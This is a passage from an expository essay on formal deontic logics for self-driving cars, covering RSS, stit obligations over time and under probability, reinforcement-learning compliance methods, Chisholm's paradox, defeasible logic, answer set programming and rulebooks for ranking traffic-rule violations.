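Neither action guarantees a crash. But slowing gently dominates, and it guarantees that β and γ don't crash, so α ought to see to it that they don't. Under RSS, α has no such duty. This argument rests only on the assumption that α's value function counts crashes between other cars, so no account of facilitation is needed.

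Mobileye considers each pair of cars separately for practical reasons. Each neighbour sets a limit on how fast α may accelerate, and α can satisfy them all by obeying the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a star-shape calculation. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that duty could contradict its duty to brake for the car in front. α would then have to consider all the cars together, which takes far more computing. The proof that nobody crashes also relies on the pairwise structure.

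None of these reasons implies that a car may endanger others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say they want a car never to be part of the cause of an accident, but they acknowledge a case that their definitions don't settle. A car swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, and the car behind can't avoid hitting it. The car behind isn't responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance. The researchers find it unclear whether the car that swerved can be blamed, since it broke a rule but wasn't in the collision.

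I think RSS could cover needless braking without giving up its simple calculations. A car could first work out its limits pair by pair, as now, and then brake no harder than those limits and its own route require. This extra rule would come last, so it could never stop a car from braking for a child. It wouldn't prevent every crash of this kind, but it would remove α's freedom to brake sharply for no reason.

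### What has become of RSS

RSS is still used in vehicles and in research. Mobility Engineering's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year* reports that Volkswagen's driverless ID. Buzz vans use Mobileye's RSS-based driving policy, and that Uber and Lyft planned to offer them in Los Angeles and Dallas from 2026. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes RSS as widely adopted but deliberately conservative, and loosens its distance requirements to find situations that a car could physically survive but that its software handles badly. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to cars that hand over some driving functions to outside services. According to *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), RSS can also supply thresholds for measuring whether a car keeps a safe margin around itself.

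RSS has had mixed success as a standard. According to Mobileye, a 2019 standard from the China ITS Industry Alliance adopts the main RSS concepts, including minimum safe distance and proper response. In the United States, Mobileye offered RSS to the engineering association IEEE as the starting point for a standards project. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Gains Traction Worldwide* gives the project's original title as "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making" and names Jack Weast, a Mobileye vice president, as its chair.

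The standard that came out of it in 2022, IEEE 2846, sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that any model must take into account, but doesn't prescribe RSS or any other model (IEEE, 2022). A model for a car following another, for instance, has to include an upper limit on how hard the one ahead will brake. German regulations already set such a limit, at 10 metres per second squared (IEEE, 2022). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had wanted regulators to settle these numbers, because assuming too low a limit may lead to a crash, while too high a limit holds up traffic.

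Mobileye no longer has a vote in the group, and Tesla does not have one either. A status report by IEEE (2026) lists eight voting companies, including Waymo and Zoox, whose employees now serve as interim chair and secretary. In April 2025 the group published guidance on applying the standard, and in May 2026 it published an amendment that covers more scenarios and road users.

One of the original scenarios places the car between a vehicle in front and one behind, so developers have to consider how quickly the driver behind will respond. Doing so would discourage some needless braking. But the original scenarios cover only the car's own interactions with other road users, not a crash it might set off between two of them.

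## Obligations over time and under probability

A DAU obligation holds at a single moment, but driving requires choices at many moments. A taxi making way for an ambulance has to pick a spot, slow down and pull in, and it can go wrong at any of these steps. A designer therefore needs to know what happens to an obligation after the car makes one choice and faces the next.

### Whether a duty survives to the next moment

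Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested several patterns of survival, writing X for "at the next moment". The simplest one looks hard to deny:

⊙[α cstit: Xφ] → X⊙[α cstit: φ]

If α ought now to ensure that φ is true at the next moment, it doesn't follow that α ought to ensure φ when that moment arrives. α may take a non-optimal action and reach a moment where its best actions no longer guarantee φ. Suppose the taxi ought to steer into a lay-by, so that it is standing off the road at the next moment. If it drives past the lay-by, it can't be standing off the road at the next moment, so it is no longer obliged to be.

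The second pattern therefore adds that α can still achieve the result:

(⊙[α cstit: ◇φ] ∧ ¬[α cstit: ◇φ] ∧ X∃[α cstit: ◇φ]) → X⊙[α cstit: ◇φ]

Here α ought to ensure that φ happens sooner or later. It doesn't ensure this now, but it still could at the next moment. This pattern fails too, because another action may now be best. Suppose stopping in the lay-by is worth 10, stopping after it is possible only on a soft verge and is worth 2 because the taxi may get stuck, and turning off at the next junction is worth 5. Having missed the lay-by, the taxi could still stop off the road, but it no longer has a duty to. That seems right here, but it also means that a car can get rid of a duty by breaking it, if the values of its remaining options allow it.

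In both counterexamples, α acts non-optimally. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore introduce a statement a*, which is true when α's present action is optimal, and prove two patterns that include it:

- (⊙[α cstit: Xφ] ∧ a*) → X⊙[α cstit: φ]
- (⊙[α cstit: ◇φ] ∧ a* ∧ ∀¬φ) → X⊙[α cstit: ◇φ]

The condition ∀¬φ means that φ is false now on every history. Without it, α might already have met the duty.

These theorems are much weaker than they look. α's optimal action guarantees Xφ, so Xφ is true on every history in that action. Histories that are still undivided at the next moment belong to the same action now, so every history through the next moment belongs to the optimal action. φ is therefore true at that moment whatever α does then. α "ought" to ensure φ only in the sense that the sliding lorry ought to hit the parked van. The same is true of ◇φ in the second theorem. The stricter principle in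 *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, which excludes duties to do the inevitable, would rule out both duties.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also consider someone who ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow, doesn't go today, and so surely ought to go tomorrow. This conclusion follows if the person acts optimally today, but again only because today's action has already made tomorrow's visit certain. They also prove it without assuming optimality, for models in which all the agent's best actions take the second option whenever it has passed up the first and can still take the second. That condition is the conclusion itself, so the result amounts to a requirement on how values are assigned.

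The problem arises because a present action must guarantee its result whatever α and everyone else choose later. A taxi 200 metres from a junction has no duty in DAU to turn left eventually, because whatever it does now, it could still turn right when it gets there.

### Strategies, and a gap the car won't use

Horty's remedy was to evaluate strategies. A strategy picks an action at each moment in a part of the tree that he called a field. As Pigozzi and van der Torre explain, an agent α strategically ought to see to it that A when every optimal strategy in the field guarantees A. If the taxi's best strategy is to keep going and then turn left, it already has a duty, while still 200 metres away, to turn left.

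But a strategy includes choices that the agent may never make. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, invented by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor is invited to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has time to do so. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. If he accepted, though, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome. Jackson and Pargetter ask whether he should accept.

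In a traffic version with Horty's values, suppose β offers by radio to hold a gap open for α, which is trying to merge. α could merge safely, but its software is so cautious that it would not use the gap.

| | α then merges | α then stays in its lane |
|---|---|---|
| α accepts the gap | 10 | 0 |
| α declines | 4 | 5 |

If α accepts and doesn't merge, β and the cars behind it have slowed down for nothing.

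Possibilists hold that α's duty depends on what α can do. It can accept and merge, which is best, so it ought to accept. Actualists hold that the duty depends on what α would do. It wouldn't merge if it accepted, so it ought to decline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a similar example, in which you are invited to an ex-partner's wedding and would get drunk and ruin it if you went.

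In Horty's logic, whether α ought to accept depends on the choice of field. If the field covers the later choices, the only optimal strategy is to accept and merge, so α ought to accept. If the field contains only the first moment, accepting leads to 10 or 0 and declining to 4 or 5. Neither dominates, so α has no duty to accept. The actualist, however, wants a duty to decline. Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that the narrow field treats the agent as gambling on its own later choice, when the reason for declining is that we know how that choice will turn out. A conditional obligation captures the actualist's view better. Given that α doesn't merge, accepting is worth 0 and declining is worth 5, so α ought to decline.

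Both answers are useful for vehicles. The planner that replies to β should use the actualist answer and account for how its own software would behave, because whether β is delayed depends on what α actually does. The engineers should use the possibilist answer, because if α ought to accept and merge but never would, they have found a fault in the way it merges.

*Probabilism* defends a third position, meant to suit people who think that freedom requires an open future. A stit tree has an open future, since α's merging and not merging are both still possible when β makes the offer. One simple way to use this is to suppose that α merges with probability p if it accepts and stays in its lane if it declines. Accepting is then worth 10p on average and declining 5, so α ought to accept if p is more than one half. DAU can't make this calculation because it has no probabilities.

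### Expected value in place of dominance

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added probabilities in 2022 with a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU). They extended it to strategies in 2024, in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. It describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for each state. Unrolling the process gives a stit tree. Each action K then has a quality:

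Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · max Q(K′)

The sum ranges over every moment m′ to which K may lead, and the maximum ranges over the actions K′ available at m′. The quality of an action is thus the average quality of the agent's best next action, weighted by the probability of each next moment. The agent α ought to see to it that A, written ⊗[α cstit: A], when every action of the highest quality guarantees A.

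Expected value addresses two complaints about dominance. The first is that dominance permits overtaking on the blind bend however bad a head-on collision might be. If overtaking is worth 10 when the road is clear and minus a million when a car is coming, and staying behind the lorry is worth 5, then under EAU α ought to stay behind unless the chance of an oncoming car is below about 1 in 200,000. The second, from McNamara, is that DAU yields too few duties. Under EAU, a robotaxi can have a duty to move off at a green light, provided that drivers who run the red are rare enough.

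The "max" in the formula is a possibilist assumption, though. It makes accepting the gap worth 10, because merging is the best thing α could do afterwards. This is harmless for a machine that will follow its best policy, but it gives the wrong result for the timid car.

An agent α has a strategic obligation to ensure A, written ⊗[α s-stit: A], when every optimal strategy guarantees A. In the merging example, α has a strategic obligation to end up in the other lane, but it has no such obligation under the momentary definition, since accepting leaves open whether α merges. A can also be a statement about probability, such as P≥0.75[¬◇playground], which means that the chance of never entering the playground is at least 75%.

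### Changing a learned policy until it complies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take in each state, and the resulting rule is its policy. The policy with the highest expected reward is not guaranteed to respect the norms, though the designer hopes it will. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives a method for correcting the policy without changing the rewards.

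The test case is a drone carrying a heart for transplant across a small grid in high wind. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. The hospital is worth 10 points and every other square costs 1, so the best policy takes the shortest route, which goes over a children's playground. Avoiding the playground makes the route almost twice as long. The drone should avoid it with a probability of at least 0.75. (The wind makes certainty impossible, and the highest achievable figure is 0.998.)

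The method calculates two gradients, which show how small changes to the policy would affect the expected reward and the probability of compliance. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried three ways of finding a compromise:

- **Mixing policies.** They blended the safest policy with the most rewarding one in 100 steps. Compliance fell below 0.75 about halfway, and the best compliant blend was simply the safest policy.
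- **Averaging the gradients.** Compliance rose to nearly 1, but the expected reward fell from 142 to just under 110.
- **Alternating between them.** The program improved compliance when it was below 0.75 and reward otherwise. Compliance settled around 0.75 and the reward came to almost 120.

The third method therefore reduced the drone's expected reward by about a sixth. The program trades any compliance beyond the threshold for more reward, so the drone still crosses the playground on about one flight in four. A real designer would need a much stricter threshold.

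A further experiment used 24 random grids in which the agent didn't know the rewards in advance. It had to avoid squares with coins, worth 5 points each, with a probability above 0.75. During learning, a "shield" blocked every action that would have violated this duty. With both the shield and alternating gradients, compliance rose and levelled off somewhat below the target. With the shield but no compliance gradient, the policy never learned to avoid the coins, and its average compliance would have fallen below 0.2 without the shield. A car trained with only a shield might also fail to learn the rule that the shield enforces.

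Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, took a more direct approach, with an algorithm that starts from a policy that meets the constraint and visits the states one at a time. In each state, it discards the actions that make compliance too unlikely, then picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward, assuming the agent follows its current policy afterwards. This assumption is actualist, but the algorithm still corrects bad choices in the policy. In the merging example, it would first correct α's later choice, since merging is better than missing the gap, and then change α's reply to β.

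The algorithm's test problems were tiny compared with driving on a street. On a process with four states, where the agent had to reach a certain state with a probability of at least 0.4, it found the best policy in four steps, with a value of 71.05. On a second problem, a robot in a six-state grid, it stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03 because no single change would have improved it, although the best compliant policy had a value of 78.71. To avoid getting stuck this way, the algorithm can sometimes pick a permitted action at random. With a harder duty on the same grid (reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.85 without entering a hazard first), the most successful setting, which picked at random 40% of the time, found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs.

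Makarova and Abbas also offer a proof that without random choices the algorithm always ends with a compliant policy that no single permitted change would improve. The proof has a gap, because the algorithm tests each state separately. Suppose a car has to reach its destination with a probability of at least 0.4. It reaches a junction half the time and otherwise fails. From the junction, a slow route always succeeds and a fast one succeeds 40% of the time. With the slow route, the car's overall chance is 0.5, so it complies. The fast route passes the algorithm's test at the junction with exactly 0.4, but it reduces the overall chance to 0.2. The algorithm needs to recalculate the probability of success from the starting state after each change.

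It is also unclear how these methods relate to obligation. In EAU, an agent has a duty only if its best policy fulfils it. The drone's best policy crosses the playground, so with those rewards the drone has no duty to avoid it. Makarova and Abbas answer that the duty comes from a second, implicit reward, and that the agent should pursue its mission using only policies that are best by that reward. But nobody has written this reward down. They concede that it might not be expressible as a sum of rewards for individual steps, and that defining it might then take a logical formula. The values would then follow from the duties, which is the reverse of Horty's theory. In practice the designer imposes the norm from outside and uses the logic to state it precisely.

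### What a car believes

The probabilities in a Markov decision process are supposed to be facts about the world, but a car has only estimates of them, which may be wrong. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) define a duty that depends on what the agent believes.

Their example, taken from the film *The Verdict*, concerns an anaesthetist. The anaesthetic is safe on an empty stomach and deadly after a meal. The patient ate an hour before admission, but the chart is wrong, and the anaesthetist is 90% confident that the patient has fasted. Giving the anaesthetic is worth 1 if the patient has fasted and −1 if not, and withholding it is worth 0. The anaesthetist then has three different duties, or lacks them:

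- **Objective:** to withhold the anaesthetic, because the patient has in fact eaten.
- **Subjective:** none. Giving it is better in one of the situations the anaesthetist can't tell apart and worse in the other, so neither action dominates.
- **Belief-based:** to give it, because its expected value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen regard the belief-based duty as a good reason to excuse the anaesthetist, who caused the death but acted on a justified belief. The duty depends on the numbers used. If the death counted as −10, the expected value of giving the anaesthetic would be −0.1, and the duty would be to withhold it.

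Belief-based duties suit a planner because an agent always knows what they are and can knowingly fulfil them, which isn't true of objective duties. A car that drives into a closed road because its map is out of date may have done what it ought to have done given its beliefs, but that doesn't excuse the company that supplied the map.

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) combines values with a logic of how actions change what agents know. In the resulting Deontic Action Model Logic, an agent ought to perform an action if no alternative has a higher expected value, averaged over all the situations the agent considers possible. The main illustration is the Miners' Puzzle. Ten miners are trapped in shaft A or shaft B, nobody knows which, and the water is rising. There are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right one saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves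 nobody, and blocking neither saves nine.

| | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the miners are in A, blocking A is best, and if they are in B, blocking B is best. DAU therefore implies that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which would be a reckless gamble. Comparing the actions by dominance gives no duty, because no action does at least as well as another in both situations. Comparing them by expected value favors blocking neither shaft, which is the sensible answer.

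The logic can also derive a duty to share information. In another of Cignarale's examples, Alice has to choose between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works but fails if the patient has a certain allergy, and the second works 40% of the time regardless. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so she expects the first drug to work 50% of the time and ought to give it. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Bethany tells her, Alice ought to give the second drug instead, so Bethany ought to tell her. By the same reasoning, a car that has just crossed a patch of ice beyond a bend ought to warn the car behind.

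So far the logic is too simple for most driving. It gives every possible situation the same weight, so a car unsure whether a shape is a child or a plastic bag would treat the two as equally likely. Cignarale plans to add probabilities. The logic also lets only one agent act at each decision point, so it can represent a warning followed by a manoeuvre, but not two drivers who choose at the same instant.

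### The two drivers with a 70% chance

On the one-lane road, where exactly one driver has to swerve, DAU gave neither driver a duty to swerve or to continue. Now suppose α believes there is a 70% chance that β will continue. Swerving is safe only if β continues, so its expected value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Continuing is safe only if β swerves, so its expected value is 0.3. α therefore ought to swerve.

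Any figure above 50% also gives α a duty to swerve, and any figure below it gives α a duty to continue. At exactly 50%, the two actions tie. EAU then yields neither duty, because it makes something a duty only if every best action involves it. Cignarale's definition, applied to the same tie, would yield both duties, and α can't fulfil both.

α's new duty to swerve doesn't by itself make the road safer. If β also believes there is a 70% chance that the other driver will continue, β ought to swerve too. If both do what they ought to do given their beliefs, they collide. They pass safely only if one driver thinks the other will probably continue, and the other thinks the first will probably swerve. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the drivers arrive at these probabilities.

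The probability that the other car continues might be estimated from experience. A company could record human drivers on such roads and find that 70% continue, which would be a reasonable estimate for a car that meets a human. But if every car in a fleet used that estimate, every car would swerve, and when two of them met, the true chance of the other continuing would be zero. If the next version of the software learned from the resulting crashes that other cars always swerve, every car would continue, and they would crash head-on instead.

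This is partly because two cars with the same software don't choose independently the way two strangers do. If their situations are symmetrical, α can infer that β will do whatever α does, so the probability of β's action depends on which option α is considering. EAU and the algorithm of Makarova and Abbas can't represent this, since they treat all other agents as part of the environment's randomness, like the wind that blows the drone off course.

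α could also estimate the probability from β's behaviour, for instance from a slight turn of its wheels. This works if β commits itself first and α still has time to react, but the two drivers have to choose at the same moment. What they need is something that gives them different numbers. The convention that the northbound car swerves would do this. If both cars know it, each can be nearly certain what the other will do, and their belief-based duties fit together.

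## Conflicting rules, exceptions and duties after a violation

A convention such as "the northbound car swerves" is one of many traffic rules, and eventually two of them will conflict. Suppose car α is driving on a two-lane road with a solid centre line when an ambulance comes up behind it. Parked cars line the kerb, so α can make way only by crossing the centre line. One rule forbids α to cross a solid line, and another requires it to let ambulances pass.

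It is easy to confuse three situations here:

- **Conflict.** Both rules apply and neither gives way to the other, so α breaks one of them whatever it does.
- **Exception.** The rule about the line doesn't apply when an ambulance needs to pass. α ought to cross and breaks no rule by doing so.
- **Duty after a violation.** α crossed the line with no ambulance in sight, to get past a queue. It broke the rule and now ought to return to its lane as soon as it safely can. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it comes into force only when another duty has been violated.

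In all three cases, a bystander would see a car on the wrong side of a solid line. But α's log should record an unavoidable violation if the rules conflicted, no violation if an exception applied, and a violation plus a new duty if α crossed the line to jump a queue. If engineers count exceptions as violations when they correct the software, they will train their cars to block ambulances rather than cross the line to let them pass.

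### Chisholm's paradox on the road

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four sentences that standard deontic logic cannot represent properly. According to Pigozzi and van der Torre, examples of this kind are still the first test for any new deontic logic. A traffic version runs:

1. α ought to give way to the ambulance.
2. It ought to be that if α gives way, it signals.
3. If α doesn't give way, it ought not to signal, because the ambulance driver would take the signal as a cue to pull out.
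4. α doesn't give way.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Let g be "α gives way" and s be "α signals". Each of the obvious translations loses one of these two features:

| Sentence | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O g | O g | O g |
| 2 | O(g → s) | O(g → s) | g → O s |
| 3 | ¬g → O ¬s | O(¬g → ¬s) | ¬g → O ¬s |
| 4 | ¬g | ¬g | ¬g |
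| Result | contradiction | 3 follows from 1 | 2 follows from 4 |

In attempt A, axiom K lets us derive O s from the first two formulas, while the last two yield O ¬s. Axiom D rules out having both. Attempt B avoids the contradiction but makes sentence 3 trivially true. Since α gives way in every ideal world, any statement beginning "if α doesn't give way" is true there, including "if α doesn't give way, it rams the ambulance". In attempt C, sentence 2 is trivially true because its condition is false.

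Adding necessity to sentences 2 and 3, which become □(g → O s) and □(¬g → O ¬s), makes the four formulas consistent and independent. But α doesn't give way, so O ¬s follows. Together with O g, this means that α gives way *without* signalling in every ideal world, although ideally it would do both.

The usual repair, which dates from the late 1960s, ranks worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into ideal and not ideal. For the ambulance, the ranking from best to worst is:

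1. α gives way and signals.
2. α gives way without signalling.
3. α does neither.
4. α signals without giving way.

O(p | q), "it ought to be that p, given q", is true when p is true in all the best worlds where q is true. O g, O(s | g) and O(¬s | ¬g) are then all true together. The ranking also handles rules such as "don't hit anyone, but if you do, hit them slowly". In standard deontic logic, a duty to hit someone slowly implies a duty to hit someone, because hitting someone slowly entails hitting them. With the ranking, the duty to hit them slowly depends only on how the worlds in which someone is hit compare with each other, so it doesn't imply a duty to hit anyone.

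The repair leaves open what α should do about its signal. Factual detachment gives α a duty not to signal, because it isn't giving way, while deontic detachment gives it a duty to signal, because it ought to give way. Accepting both duties brings the contradiction back. Pigozzi and van der Torre pose the problem for a condition that is unalterably true, which suggests a rule for a planner. While α can still give way, it ought to give way and signal. Once its engine has died and it can't move, it ought not to signal. If α could move but its software never would, the case is like Professor Procrastinate's, and the violation isn't settled yet.

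A second difficulty is combining rankings that come from different rules. It is best if nobody is hurt, worse if a cyclist is hurt and α helps, and worst if α leaves the hurt cyclist. Neither this ranking nor the one for the ambulance determines whether α should leave a hurt cyclist to clear the road.

### When one car's violation creates another's duty

Another version of the example adds a lane on α's right, with car β in it. β ought to make room for α to move over. If β makes room, α ought to stay on its own side of the solid line, but if β doesn't, α ought to cross it. In this case, β doesn't make room.

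α ought to stay under deontic detachment but ought to cross under factual detachment. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe the same pattern for punishment, where one agent ought to sanction another only if the other disobeys. They observe that the paradox disappears, "in a way", once the formulas include time or the agent who has each duty. β's failure comes first, so α ought to stay at one moment and to cross at the next. α should also have no violation on its record, because only β violated a duty.

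In traffic, α can't easily tell a car that won't move from one that is slow to start. If two cars each have a fallback for when the other fails, both may wait, conclude that the other has failed, and then take the fallback and collide. The rule for β therefore needs a deadline, as Broersen argued of duties in general, and only one car should have the fallback.

### Rules with priorities

Legislators rarely attach every exception to a rule. They state the rule and let a stronger one override it. Defeasible deontic logic works the same way. As Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, describe it, a theory consists of facts, rules, and a relation that specifies which rules are stronger than which. A defeasible rule, written ⇒, yields its conclusion unless a stronger rule that also applies opposes it. The subscript O marks the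 conclusion as an obligation. The ambulance case needs two rules and a priority:

- r₁: solid line ⇒_O ¬cross
- r₂: ambulance behind, no other room ⇒_O cross
- r₂ > r₁

If there is no ambulance, only r₁ applies and α ought not to cross. If there is one, r₂ defeats r₁, so α ought to cross and no longer has a duty to stay. This is an exception, so crossing breaks no rule. If the designer leaves out the priority, the conflict is unresolved and the two rules block each other, so α has neither duty instead of two contradictory ones.

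The operator ⊗ expresses duties that arise after a violation. The conclusion "¬cross ⊗ return" means that α ought not to cross and that, if the facts include a crossing, it ought to return. The chain can include further duties, such as switching on the hazard lights if α can't return.

The logic suits traffic law because a legislator can add an exception as a new rule with a priority, without rewriting the old one. Waldner and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bhuiyan and others that used the logic in simulation to check automated vehicles' manoeuvres against traffic rules.

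### Norms as constraints on answer sets

Answer set programming is a style of logic programming in which the computer looks for every consistent set of conclusions that a program allows. Each set, called an answer set, describes one possible world. In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues write duties as constraints that eliminate worlds.

Their method relies on two kinds of negation. The expression `-p` means that p is definitely false, while `not p` means only that the program can't establish p. A duty to bring about p when q holds becomes `:- q, not p.`, which eliminates every world where q is true and p isn't established. For the ambulance, a designer could write:

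- `:- solid_line, not exception, not -cross.`
- `exception :- ambulance_behind, no_other_room.`
- `:- ambulance_behind, not way_clear.`

The first line forbids crossing unless there is an exception, the second defines the exception, and the third requires α to clear the way. If the program generates one world where α crosses and one where it stays, the constraints eliminate the one where it stays. Without the exception, they eliminate both, and the program has no answer.

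Under these constraints, α must prove that an action complies with the rules before taking it. If α may not enter an occupied lane, for example, it must establish that the lane is empty, and having seen nobody there isn't enough. This is sensible for a car in fog, but it can also leave α with no permitted action.

If the program records a violation as a fact, for example that α has crossed without an excuse, and the ban on crossing applies to that same world, the program has no answer set. This repeats the mistake of reading □ as "ought". Gupta and colleagues avoid it by evaluating the condition of a duty in the current world and the duty itself in the worlds accessible from it. "α has crossed" can then be true now, while "α is back in its lane" has to be true in every acceptable world. They report that their approach resolves the old paradoxes of deontic logic. However, "it ought to be that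 if q then p" and "if q, then it ought to be that p" become the same line of code, so the programmer has to keep track of which world each part refers to.

### Rulebooks

Rulebooks measure how badly α breaks a rule, rather than whether it does. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed them for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a Boston company, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks*, by Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli (February 2026), gives a fuller account.

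Each rule assigns every outcome a number for how much the outcome violates the rule, with 0 for full compliance. The designer then orders the rules, and can rank one above another, rank two equally, or leave two incomparable. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x violates less than y does.

Suppose avoiding collisions ranks above making way for ambulances, which ranks above staying behind the line:

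| | Collision | Delay to the ambulance | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| α stays | 0 | 40 s | 0 m |
| α crosses partly | 0 | 4 s | 0.8 m |
| α crosses fully | 0 | 0 s | 2 m |

Crossing fully is best, because four seconds of delay outweigh any distance over the line. If that seems excessive, the designer can set a threshold below which all violations of a rule count as equally acceptable, as in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026). With a threshold of five seconds, both ways of crossing satisfy the ambulance rule, so α should cross only partly.

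α still violates the rule about the line, because its priority is lower but the rule continues to apply. Defeasible logic would record no violation. A designer who wants the rulebook's record to agree with the law has to write the exception into the rule itself, so that crossing for an ambulance scores 0.

If the violation score grows with the time α spends over the line, the duty to return needs no extra rule, because α gets a lower score by going back sooner. But a duty that doesn't reduce the violation needs its own rule, such as the duty to stop and help after a crash, which doesn't make the crash less severe.

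Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* contrasts rulebooks with the common practice of combining all goals into one weighted score. With weights, enough saved time can outweigh safety, and the total doesn't show why the robot made its choice. Slutsky also sees the law setting the most important priorities and manufacturers adding others. Censi and colleagues prove that a designer can add priorities, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any of the rulebook's existing strict preferences.

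This freedom can be risky. If the law left the ambulance and the solid line incomparable, all three of α's options would be optimal, including staying. One manufacturer could then rank the ambulance higher and another the line, and both would comply. (Who should set the ranking is a separate question.)

Even a complete ranking of the rules may not determine what to do under uncertainty. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding them ranks above keeping to the lane, which ranks above traffic flow and comfort. If the car slows gently, the chance that someone steps out rises from 0.1% to 1%, because some pedestrians think it is yielding. If the designer tolerates a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car should keep its speed and its lane. If not, it should move a metre out of its lane if the designer tolerates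 that deviation, and otherwise brake to a stop.

### When every option breaks the top rule

Suppose α has crossed the line and the ambulance is passing on its right when a motorcycle comes round the bend. α can brake and hit the motorcycle at 15 km/h, or swerve back and hit the ambulance at 30 km/h. Both options break the top rule, which is not to hit anyone.

In answer set programming, the constraint eliminates both worlds and leaves no answer. α then does whatever its engineers chose for that case. Some answer set systems offer weak constraints, which rank worlds by their violations instead of eliminating them, but Gupta and colleagues' translation doesn't use these.

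When a collision is unavoidable, defeasible deontic logic still gives α a duty not to hit anyone, which doesn't help it choose what to do. The logic can guide the choice only if somebody has written a fallback such as "¬hit ⊗ brake", which says that α ought to brake if it violates the duty not to hit anyone. α would have this duty even if braking led to the worse crash, because the rule doesn't compare speeds. The fallback also takes effect only when the facts show a violation, and by then it is too late to brake. The planner would have to treat an unavoidable collision as a fact before it happens.

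A rulebook always ranks the options. Censi and colleagues use no concept of infeasibility, because a car has to do something even when every outcome is terrible. Ethan, a language for programming autonomous aircraft, likewise ranks ethical concerns to find the least bad plan. Because rulebooks always give a ranking, they are the best of the three methods for emergencies, but the answer depends on the score. If the score is the square of the speed at impact, braking scores 225 and swerving 900, so α should brake. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. By that measure α might have to swerve, because bodywork protects the ambulance crew but not a motorcyclist.

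Censi and colleagues also show how a rulebook can account for fault. In their example, a car can't stop for an obstacle in its lane and can avoid it only by hitting an oncoming vehicle. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ranks above avoiding those that others cause, the car should hit the obstacle. This captures the idea of responsibility in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety but none of the safe distances, although they describe it as capturing Responsibility-Sensitive Safety fully. Taken strictly, the ranking would also require a car to accept any amount of harm that is somebody else's fault to avoid a scratch that is its own fault.

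Some apparent conflicts depend on how far ahead the planner looks. In *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026), a rescue vehicle is ordered to save John and discovers Sheila on the way. A version that weighs rescues and avoids hazards detours to collect Sheila, and John's deadline expires. Its calculation compares the present only with the moment it picks up Sheila, so it leaves out John's later death. Another version first checks whether it can still reach John in time. It refuses the detour, saves John and then rescues a third victim, Max.

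Rulebooks also take a lot of computation. Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*, note that finding every optimal path can take time exponential in the size of the problem. Their approximate search can be a hundred or more times faster. It lets the designer set a tolerance for each rule, but in one example a tolerance of 1 lets a path replace another path even though it violates the top rule 1.9 times as much, so the tolerance for collisions should be zero.

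If the planner needs only one optimal choice, it can first put all the rules into a single order, which is always possible without contradicting the original rulebook. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses this approach. Its algorithm goes through the rules from the top and discards policies that exceed a rule's threshold. If no policy meets the threshold, it minimises the excess. The algorithm can stop at any time and report a bound on how far its answer may be from the best. This is useful on a motorway slip road, one of the paper's test cases, where a car can't wait for the optimal policy.

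Writing the rules down also remains difficult. The page for *Behavior Taxonomies and Rulebooks for Safety-Assured Autonomous Driving* (2026), a June workshop at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, describes the requirements for automated driving as fragmented, difficult to formalise and hard to certify.

### Legal reasoning inside a robot's planner

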